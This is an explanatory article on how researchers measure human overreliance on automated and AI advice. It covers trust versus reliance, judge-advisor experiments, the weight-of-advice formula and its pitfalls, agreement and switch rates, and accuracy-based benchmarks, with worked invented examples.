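# Measuring overreliance on automated and AI advice

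## What counts as relying too much on an aid?

Overreliance means following an automated aid when one should not, and it is usually unintentional. The aid can be an autopilot, a collision alarm, a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray or a chatbot that answers a tax question. Whether the aid runs on a single fixed rule or a large AI model, the user must decide each time whether to act on its output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the common definition, which covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable.

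Concern about overreliance predates today's AI models. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automatic systems, begins with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also rely too little on automation. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse", terms that engineers and psychologists still use.

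Saying that someone relies "too much" on an aid is a judgement about what they should have done. A recording of their behaviour shows only what they did, so researchers have to supply the standard themselves.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers in this field mostly distinguish overreliance from too much trust. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person acts on the aid's output.

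Lee and See separated trust from reliance because workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, and a researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" risks attributing those effects to trust. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, for a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and sometimes for the act of depending on someone. Lee and See ordered these meanings with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but run out of time or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

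People can also follow an aid without trusting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an advisor but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Another customer may trust the advisor in general but reject one recommendation as a mistake.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how a computer program influenced the decisions of breast screening specialists who said they mistrusted it. The program placed prompts on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to draw a specialist's attention to areas that might be cancerous. The specialist then decided whether to recall the patient for more tests. The evidence of influence came from cancers that are difficult to detect, where the specialist is very unsure and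 has no better source to consult, so even a doubtful prompt can seem worth using.

Experiments that don't distinguish trust from reliance are hard to compare. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two such experiments on XAI (explainable AI). Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a machine's help and found that explanations raised trust, measured as the percentage of cases where people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and found that the style of explanation did not change trust, measured by a questionnaire score. The results seem to conflict but may not, because the first study measured behavior and the second measured an attitude.

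People's attitudes toward an aid and their tendency to follow its advice tend to go together, but only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = .425) between a questionnaire score and following the AI's recommendations, so finding out whether people rely too much requires observing what they do.

### What happens in one trial

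Reliance is hard to observe because a person whose answer matches the aid's may have taken it from the aid or reached it alone. To tell which, researchers need to know what the person thought before the aid gave any output.

The usual method comes from psychological research on advice between people, which calls the person who decides the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor". In each trial of a judge-advisor design, the judge gives an initial answer without help, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. The researchers know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and score the advice and both of the judge's answers against it.

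Schemmer and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 people. Each participant read a hotel review, classified it as genuine or fake, saw the AI's classification and could then revise their own. The researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written those for an earlier research data set.

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. On a task with two options they look like this:

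| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The aid confirms a right answer and the person keeps it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person drops a right answer although the aid confirms it |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gives up a right answer for wrong advice |
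| Wrong | Right | Right | The person gives up a wrong answer for right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person keeps a wrong answer against right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The aid confirms a wrong answer and the person keeps it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person drops a wrong answer although the aid confirms it |

When there are only two options, a person and an aid who are both wrong have given the same answer, and they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. With three or more options, they can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, a doctor and an aid can name two different wrong diseases. If the final diagnosis is also wrong, that alone doesn't show whether the doctor kept the original diagnosis, switched to the aid's or chose another.

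Reliance can be observed only on trials where the advice contradicts the person's initial answer, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave trials where the two agree out of their measure. When the initial answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the aid or on themselves. And when someone abandons an answer that the aid has just confirmed, it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes what they did.

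An aid that confirms a person's answer may still have an effect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A person who was about to recheck their answer may therefore not do so. The final answer would be the same either way, so a record of three answers per trial cannot show this effect.

### Why following a wrong aid does not settle the matter

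The simplest test would count the trials on which the aid was wrong and the final answer matched it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no settled definition of appropriate reliance, but that a common one is agreeing with correct recommendations and disagreeing with incorrect ones. The count fits that definition and is easy to make, but it lumps together people who behaved very differently.

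Two physicians might each receive a wrong all-clear from an aid for a patient with cancer. The first had already diagnosed the cancer and withdraws the diagnosis. The second had seen nothing suspicious, and the aid's advice matches that judgment. Both submit the same wrong answer and both patients go untreated, but the aid changed only the first outcome. Schemmer and colleagues see a major ethical difference between a person who abandoned a correct decision because of the advice and a person who could not have solved the case alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found three schemes in use for the eight patterns, but the oldest labels both physicians over-reliant.

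A person who accepts wrong advice may also have had good reason to follow it. They don't know the right answer when they decide; they have only the case, the advice and some sense of how often the aid is right. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from Wang and colleagues (2008) in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. Someone who always follows the automation will accept a wrong output in about one case in a hundred, but will make many more errors if they reject advice at random to avoid that one.

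Whether accepting a wrong output counts as overreliance depends largely on the kind of mistake the aid makes. If its errors are random, with no pattern a person could notice, the most accurate policy is to always follow the aid when it is better than the person on average and never when it is worse. Someone who follows a better aid is therefore not to blame for accepting its wrong outputs. If the errors are systematic, judging case by case can improve accuracy. For example, if an aid regularly misclassifies very short hotel reviews, an attentive reader can learn to overrule it on those and follow it on the rest, and may end up more accurate than either the aid or an unaided reader. Accepting a wrong output on a short review then looks more like a lapse.

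Researchers disagree about whether accepting all of an aid's advice is appropriate, even when it gives better results. Wang and colleagues call it appropriate to rely on the 99% system every time, because performance goes up. Raees and Papangelis hold that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. Wang and colleagues judge reliance by how good the final answers are, while Raees and Papangelis judge it by whether the person told good advice from bad. The first standard can be enough for an employer who only wants fewer errors, but a hospital that keeps a doctor in the process to catch the aid's mistakes needs the second.

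The breast-screening research shows how sensible behaviour can produce the errors that people call over-reliant. Alberdi and colleagues use the term "normative reliance" for reliance that fits a rational decision process. Suppose the program catches most cancers. Specialists learn from experience that an area without a prompt is probably harmless. They also know that screening services cannot cope with too many recalls, so they begin to require stronger signs before recalling a patient whom the program has not flagged. They will then miss some cancers that the program missed and that they would have caught unaided, though they may still miss fewer overall than before. An investigator who looked only at the missed cancers would conclude that the specialists were complacent, and might recommend training to correct a fault they do not have.

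The outcome-based definition can even classify the same behaviour as both under-reliance and over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a recurring experimental result in which people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests they follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition counts as over-reliance.

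The same person can seem to rely on an aid both too much and too little. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 two-option trials, and a person accepts all 10 of its wrong outputs and rejects 5 of its right ones, getting 85 answers right. The person made 10 errors of over-reliance and 5 of under-reliance, and so seems too trusting. But following the aid every time would have given 90 right answers, so the person also seems too sceptical. A designer who tried to fix the over-reliance by making people warier of every output would probably lower the score further. This person lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the aid's wrong outputs from its right ones, which neither "too trusting" nor "too sceptical" describes.

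Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers need to state a benchmark when they call reliance excessive. They propose the behaviour of a rational decision-maker who has the same information, though other benchmarks are possible. Without a stated benchmark, two researchers can look at the same trials and one can report over-reliance while the other reports under-reliance.

### Two invented participants

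Measures of reliance are easiest to compare on a single set of numbers. The numbers below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

Participants A and B work through the same 100 two-option trials with the same aid. They give the same initial answers, so any difference between them comes from how they treat the advice. Each is right on 70 trials before seeing any advice, and the aid is right on 80.

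| Before the final answer | Trials | Trials on which A switches to the aid | Trials on which B switches to the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, aid right | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Person right, aid wrong | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Person wrong, aid right | 22 | 11 | 14 |
| Person wrong, aid wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros occur because neither participant ever changes an answer that the aid confirms. The aid is wrong on 20 trials. On 8 of them, A and B had already made the same mistake as the aid, and they submit it unchanged, like the physician who had seen nothing suspicious. On the other 12, they started with the right answer, so following the aid would make them wrong.

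## How far do people move a number toward advice?

Participants A and B could only keep their answer or switch to the aid's. When the answer is a number, such as a price, a distance or a date, a person can also move part of the way toward the advice, so researchers can measure how far someone moved as well as whether they moved.

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor design in 1995. Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) used its sequence of initial answer, advice and final answer to study numerical estimates. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, describes a typical experiment. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their earlier estimate (1905, say) beside another student's (1830, say), and gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus if it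 was more accurate than average. They never saw the correct dates, so they had no feedback on how good the advice was.

From these three numbers researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the initial answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example with an initial answer of 150, advice of 163 and a final answer of 155. If these are guesses at a man's weight in pounds, the person moved 5 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5 / 13 = 0.38. A value of 0 means the person kept the initial answer, 1 means they adopted the advice, and 0.5 means they split the difference. The formula also works when the initial answer is higher than the advice. A person who starts at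 176 and comes down to 171 has also moved 5 of the 13 pounds.

The name comes from rearranging the formula so that the final answer is a weighted average of the other two numbers. Here the average is 0.38 × 163 + 0.62 × 150, or about 155.

Because the result is a proportion, researchers can compare tasks that use different units, such as years, pounds or kilometres. But the formula leaves out the correct answer, so moving 38% of the way toward a gross error gets the same score as moving 38% of the way toward excellent advice.

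### Advice from other people

People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In Yaniv's experiment, the average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The students had no obvious reason to favour their own estimates, since their advisors came from the same student population and missed the true date by 50 years on average, compared with 56 years for the students' own first estimates.

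The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56 to 45 years. To find out how much the discounting had hurt their accuracy, Yaniv calculated the best weight for each question. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, so a student who first guessed 1905 and was advised 1830 should have moved 36 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.48. The best weight averaged 0.44 across all the questions, 0.17 more than the students used. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut their errors by only another 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance, so most of the benefit came from considering a second estimate at all.

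Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the advisor's. He also found that the half of the students whose first estimates were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33. That would fit his explanation, since the less accurate students could perhaps recall less in support of their own dates.

A rival explanation is that people overrate themselves. Yaniv objects that this does not explain why people who know less take more advice, or why people give good advice more weight than poor advice, as he and Kleinberger had found earlier. The objection is not decisive, since people can overrate themselves in general and still notice when they know little about a particular question.

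*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward advice if the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% if it was neutral and 48% if it suggested high quality. People therefore discount advice even from advisors who seem good, but discounting only partly protects them from bad advice, because they still move almost a third of the way toward advice from an advisor who seems poor.

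### Advice from algorithms

Many psychologists expected people to discount an algorithm's advice even more heavily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported in 2015 that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when the human was less accurate. Other researchers then cited the result as evidence of a general "algorithm aversion".

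In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then learned that another estimate was 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' estimates, while others read that it was the earlier participants' average estimate. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. Participants then gave a final estimate, and those who were accurate entered a raffle for $10.

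The researchers repeated the comparison with forecasts of where songs would rank in the American charts and with predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another. They also ran the photograph task again with university participants.

| Task | Participants | Weight when the label was "algorithm" | Weight when the label was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
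| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.12 to 0.16 each time. But when Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to give advice labeled as human 0.14 more weight than advice labeled as algorithmic.

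The result is consistent with that of Dietvorst and his colleagues, whose participants turned away from the algorithm after seeing it fail. Logg's participants had not seen their algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had no performance information also either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

The preference also depends on who receives the advice. In another experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public made the photograph estimate and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals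 were men, for example), so expertise may not fully explain these results.

These algorithms gave a single number. A language model can argue for its advice over several turns, and experiments with live models often record a decision to which weight of advice does not apply. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people made a decision about a donation after talking to a language model, after talking to another person or without any advice. Their final decisions did not differ between the three conditions, although people preferred the AI's advice. Comparisons of human and machine advisors are weaker when participants doubt that the human advisor is human. In this experiment, only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed they had, though the donation result was the same when the researchers analyzed only those who believed it.

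*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who talk with an AI assistant over repeated trials can adjust to its reliability if they learn the correct answers, but not otherwise. Without that feedback, the weight of advice mostly reflects what people expect of an aid, so a high weight cannot show that they ignored its record.

### Where the ratio breaks down

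If the advice equals the initial answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Reliance therefore can't be detected when the two agree, which is also true when people choose between two options.

Near-agreement causes more trouble in practice, because the ratio is still defined but small changes in the final answer can alter it greatly. Suppose a person guesses 162 pounds and the aid's estimate is 163. If the person then rounds to 165, they have moved 3 pounds when the gap was only 1, so the weight of advice is 3. If they round to 160, it is −2. One such value can distort an average. Nine people with a weight of 0.3 and one with a weight of 3 average 0.57, so the group appears to have moved more than halfway toward the advice, even though nine of its ten members moved less than a third of the way.

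Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 also occur when the gap is wide. A person who starts at 150, sees 163 and answers 165 gets 15 / 13 = 1.15. They may have reasoned that if the man is heavier than they thought, he may be heavier than the aid's estimate too. A person who moves away from the advice and answers 148 gets −2 / 13 = −0.15. If a researcher ignores the signs when calculating the weight, this score becomes +0.15 and the person is counted as having moved toward the advice.

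Researchers deal with such values in several ways. Yaniv treated the weight as well defined only when the final estimate lay between the initial estimate and the advice, which happened in over 95% of cases. Logg and colleagues changed weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. Others leave out trials where the initial estimate and the advice differed by less than some minimum.

Each remedy has a drawback. Replacing 1.15 with 1 makes someone who overshot the advice look like someone who copied it, and replacing −0.15 with 0 makes someone who moved away from the advice look like someone who ignored it. Leaving out trials with small gaps tends to discard those on which people knew the answer best, because the person's and the aid's estimates will often be close when both are accurate. An average weight is hard to interpret unless the report states which rule the researchers used.

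### Near and distant advice

The weight of advice also depends on how far the advice is from the initial answer. In one of Yaniv's later experiments, a computer created advice for 76 students by adding a set number of years to their initial estimates or subtracting it from them. Among the more knowledgeable half, the average weight was 0.31 when the advice was 15 to 20 years away, 0.28 at 40 to 45 years and 0.23 at 70 to 75 years. Among the less knowledgeable half, the weight started higher and showed the same decline.

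People can give distant advice a lower weight and still move further toward it. For the more knowledgeable students, a weight of 0.31 on advice about 18 years from their own estimate is a movement of between 5 and 6 years. A weight of 0.23 on advice about 72 years away is a movement of nearly 17 years, about three times as far.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that using only three categories of distance could hide a drop in weight at very short distances, because all "near" advice is averaged together. In six experiments that covered distance more finely, they found that people gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance from their own initial estimates and less to advice that was very near or very far.

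Advice very close to people's own estimates received little weight, mainly because many people didn't change their estimate at all. Someone who has guessed 150 pounds and sees 152 may treat the two as the same answer. The advice still affected them, though, because closer advice made them more confident in their own estimate. A weight of 0 can therefore mean that a person dismissed the advice or took it as confirmation, and researchers need a confidence rating to tell which.

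Schultze and colleagues also found that people moved their estimates by more units when the advice was further from their own view, although the movement grew more slowly than the gap. This did not support an idea they tested from research on attitudes, that people reject extreme messages and so change their minds less, in absolute terms, once a message is far enough from their own view.

People may give more weight to an aid whose estimates differ moderately from their own than to one whose estimates are close to their own, even if they don't trust it more. Comparing the weight people give to two aids can therefore be misleading. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the same number and assigning the labels at random, so the gaps between the advice and people's own estimates were similar in both groups apart from chance.

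Advice can also change a person's initial answers on later questions. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate the distances between European capitals. Some received advice from one earlier participant throughout, some from a different participant each time, and some received none. Over three experiments, people who had received advice made better first estimates on new pairs of cities, especially if the advice was good. Someone who tends to guess too low, for example, can notice that the advice is usually higher and adjust. The weight of advice doesn't capture this learning, because it measures only how far a person moves from each initial answer. A person who has learned a lot from an aid may start so close to its estimates that they have little room to move toward them.

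### What an average of 0.4 can hide

A group can have an average weight of 0.4 even if nobody in it moves a little less than halfway toward the advice. Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that individual weights typically cluster in three places, with peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. In Yaniv's earlier work, the weight was between 0 and 0.3 on 58% of trials, between 0.4 and 0.6 on 20%, and between 0.7 and 1 on 22%.

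Three invented groups of ten people show how different behaviour can produce the same average:

| Group | People who decline the advice | People who compromise | People who adopt the advice | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10, each with a weight of 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| R | 3 | 5, each with a weight of 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The difference becomes serious when the aid is wrong. Suppose the answer is the dose of a drug, 150 units is correct, and an error of more than 25 units is dangerous. Everyone begins with the correct dose and then sees advice of 200. In group P, all ten people end at 170, which is wrong but not dangerous. In group Q, six stay at 150 and four move to 200, which puts four patients in danger even though the average weight is 0.4 in both groups.

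Himmelstein and Budescu split how people respond to advice into two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Those who compromise then decide how far to move. The statistical model estimates the probabilities of the three choices separately from the size of the compromise, so researchers can test whether the advice's label, or its distance from the person's initial estimate, affects the first choice, the size of the compromise or both.

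Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to the data of Logg and colleagues and found that the preference for algorithms came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt advice outright if it was labeled "algorithm", and those who compromised did not account for the effect. The national security professionals, who had seemed to discount all advice, were also more likely to adopt it from an algorithm than from a person. In the six experiments on distance, advice very close to people's own estimates had low weight mostly because people chose to decline it.

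These findings show that the average weight on the algorithm's advice rose from 0.30 to 0.45 because more people dropped their own estimate completely, not because everyone moved a little further toward the algorithm. This matters for overreliance because people who drop their own estimate take on the algorithm's full error when it is wrong.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same two-stage approach to 49 judge-advisor studies with over 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

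### Two weights for the same advice

Researchers can get quite different average weights from the same data, depending on how they calculate them. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, report two calculations for one forecasting experiment. Sixty-nine participants played city managers as a university course assignment. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a numerical recommendation and then submitted a final forecast. The recommendation appeared to come from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance and used no live AI model.

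| Source named to participants | Fitted weight | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The fitted weight indicates that people moved well over halfway toward the enterprise AI's advice and followed it more than the other sources, but the average of individual weights indicates that they moved less than halfway and followed it least.

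For the right-hand column, Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the usual ratio for every round, left out rounds with a gap of less than five units and cut the ratios off at 0 and 1. They averaged the ratios for each participant and then across participants. For the fitted weight, they looked for one number w that best predicts all the final forecasts for a given source, on the assumption that everyone moves the same fraction w of the gap. "Best" here means the smallest total of squared prediction errors:

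Σ [(final − initial) − w × (advice − initial)]²

The w that minimises this sum is also an average of the individual ratios, but with each round weighted by the square of its gap (Liu and Sinchaisri also restrict w to between 0 and 1). Suppose the gap is 10 in one round and the person moves 1, a ratio of 0.1, while in another the gap is 100 and the person moves 70, a ratio of 0.7. The plain average is 0.4, but the fitted weight is (10 × 1 + 100 × 70) / (10² + 100²) = 0.69, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

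The rules for extreme values can't explain the disagreement in this experiment. Liu and Sinchaisri recalculated the average with four different minimum gaps, with and without the cut-offs, and it stayed between 0.38 and 0.39 for enterprise AI, at 0.41 for personal AI and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the human expert. The fitted weights must be higher because people moved a larger fraction of the way on rounds with large gaps, whereas Yaniv found that this fraction declined as the gap grew. Participants may have moved further on those rounds because their first forecast was often a wild guess, which they were glad to replace.

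Neither column shows which source people relied on most. The differences between the averages were small enough to be due to chance, and the uncertainty ranges of the fitted weights overlap widely (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI and 0.36 to 0.70 for personal AI). Each source also came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks could explain any difference between sources.

The average of individual weights describes how a typical participant treated a typical recommendation, while the fitted weight is closer to how much advice shifted the forecasts in total. The total shift matters more to a city whose losses grow with the size of its errors. Fitting also works when someone receives two recommendations at once, where the simple ratio does not apply. In rounds with both AI sources, the fitted weights were 0.35 for the participant's own forecast, 0.37 for enterprise AI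 and 0.28 for personal AI.

Both calculations cover only advice that people have seen. In ten other rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it. A weight of 0.6 overstates how much someone relies on an aid they rarely open.

### What weight would be most accurate?

To call a weight too high, one needs to know what weight would have been right. Suppose that a person and an aid both estimate people's weights, that neither is consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The person's typical error is 20 pounds and the aid's is 10. If the person gives the aid's advice a weight of w, the expected squared error of the final answer is

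(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

This is smallest when w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. The better the aid is compared with the person, the closer the best weight comes to 1, but it never quite gets there, because even a worse estimate contains some independent information. The square root of the expected squared error gives a typical error for each way of using the advice:

| What the person does | Weight of advice | Typical error in pounds |
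|---|---|---|
| Keeps their own estimate | 0 | 20.0 |
| Discounts the advice | 0.3 | 14.3 |
| Averages the two estimates | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Weights them by accuracy | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Chooses the aid's estimate | 1 | 10.0 |

Weighting by accuracy gives the best result, but it requires the person to know how accurate each estimate is. Suppose a person's typical error is 20 pounds and the aid's is 10, but the person believes the reverse. They will give the advice a weight of 0.2, and their typical error will be 16.1 pounds. If they instead choose the estimate they think is better, they will keep their own, with its typical error of 20 pounds. Averaging gives 11.2 pounds whatever they believe, so it is a sensible policy for someone who can't tell which estimate is better. Choosing the better estimate beats averaging only if its squared error is less than a third of the other's and the person picks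 correctly.

The calculation changes if the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they draw on the same information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice in this example rises from 0.8 to 1, so the person would be most accurate by copying the aid.

Logg and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind in an experiment with 671 people. Some received an estimate from one randomly chosen earlier participant. Such an advisor is on average as accurate as the person being advised, so the best weight is 0.5. Others received an algorithm's estimate, based on the answers of 314 earlier participants. A single guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so the researchers set the best weight at 1. People gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the single person 0.24. They relied more on the algorithm, but by this standard they also under-relied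 on it more, falling short of the best weight by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the single person.

### When is a weight too high?

The same weight can be too low for one aid and too high for another. In the example above, the best weight is 0.8, so a person who gives the aid a weight of 0.4 relies on it too little. If the aid's typical error were 40 pounds instead of 10, the best weight would be 0.2. A weight of 0.4 would then leave the person with a typical error of 20 pounds, the same as without the aid, and any higher weight would make the error larger. A researcher who knows only that the weight was 0.4 cannot tell whether the person relied on the aid too little or too much.

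People whose average weight matches the benchmark may still be poor at telling good advice from bad. If half the advice is good, a person can average 0.5 by adopting every good estimate and rejecting every bad one, or by going halfway every time. To distinguish these patterns, researchers have to compare the weights on good and bad advice. Yaniv did this in the experiment with computer-made advice, half of which pointed toward the true date and half away from it. When advice was farthest from their own estimates, the more knowledgeable students gave it a weight of 0.27 if it was helpful and 0.18 if it was misleading. They had some ability to recognise misleading advice but still moved toward it.

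A reasonable weight on advice can look excessive in hindsight when it is judged on a single question. In the study of national security professionals, participants forecast whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice, from participants in a forecasting tournament, put the probability at 12%. The sanctions came on 29 December. Anyone who moved from 40% to 12% became less accurate by following the advice, even if forecasts from the tournament generally deserved that much weight.

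## How often do people agree with an aid or switch to its answer?

Someone who must call a hotel review genuine or fake cannot move 38% of the way toward the advice. When the answers are fixed options, researchers count how often the final answer matches the aid's. They use two measures, which differ in the trials they include:

agreement rate = trials where the final answer matches the advice / all trials

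switch rate = trials where the person drops a different initial answer for the advice / trials where the initial answer differed from the advice

Many papers call these two rates the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the studies they reviewed, often together.

Participants A and B, from the invented example, kept all 58 + 8 = 66 answers that the aid confirmed. On the other 34 trials, A switched 6 + 11 = 17 times and B switched 3 + 14 = 17 times. Both have an agreement rate of (66 + 17) / 100 = 83% and a switch rate of 17 / 34 = 50%. But B ends with 81 right answers and A with 75. The two measures can't distinguish A from B because they don't depend on whether a switch was right.

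Some papers describe the switch rate loosely, as how often people change their answer after seeing advice. Dividing A's 17 switches by all 100 trials would give 17% instead of 50%, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing studies.

### Agreement without advice

The 66 trials on which A and B already had the aid's answer are the overlap, meaning the agreement that would have occurred without any advice. Their agreement rate would have been 66% even if they had never looked at the aid. They changed their answers on only 17 trials, so the 83% agreement rate can exaggerate how much they relied on it.

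If people keep every answer that the aid confirms, the two measures are related by

agreement rate = overlap + (1 − overlap) × switch rate

For A and B, this is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83.

Overlap grows with the skill of both the person and the aid, because two parties who are usually right usually give the same answer. Suppose a person is right with probability p on a two-option task, the aid is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the overlap is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the aid is right 90% of the time, its overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% with an expert who is also right 90% of the time, and 50% with a novice who guesses at random. An expert who ignores the aid completely would therefore agree with it more often (82%) than a novice who switches to its answer in half of all disagreements (75%), even though only the novice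 relies on it.

Overlap is even larger when the person and the aid tend to make errors on the same cases. If their errors had been independent of the aid's, A and B would have matched the aid on 62 trials instead of 66.

### Fewer and harder trials

The switch rate removes overlap by excluding every trial on which the person already had the aid's answer, but this leaves far fewer trials. One additional switch would raise A's agreement rate by 1 percentage point but A's switch rate by about 3. If A had a stable tendency to switch half the time, chance alone could easily produce a switch rate anywhere from 33% to 67% over 34 trials. A person whose initial answers always match the aid's has no switch rate.

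The remaining trials are also harder than average. A and B were initially right on 58 of the 66 trials where they agreed with the aid (88%), but on only 12 of the 34 where they disagreed with it (35%). The aid's accuracy was also lower on the disagreements, at 65% compared with 88%. When a person and the aid disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and cases that either gets wrong tend to be difficult. A switch rate of 50% on these cases may therefore be a poor guide to what people do on ordinary ones.

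The person's skill also affects which trials count. A novice disagrees with a good aid on many easy cases, while an expert disagrees with it mostly on difficult ones. If the novice switches more often, this may be because the novice's mistakes are easier to recognise once pointed out. Comparing the two on cases where both disagreed with the aid would reduce this problem but leave even fewer trials.

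### Early experiments on AI advice

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used both measures to study whether people follow a model more when they hear that it is accurate. In the first experiment, 1,994 people read information about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one of the daters would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some people read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

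People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in agreement rates and 6.1% of the variation in switch rates. Halfway through, participants learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. After that, stated accuracy explained only 0.7% of the variation in agreement rates and 1.4% in switch rates. Much of the difference between the two measures probably arises because people differ in how often they match the model on their own, which partly masks the effect on switching in the agreement rates.

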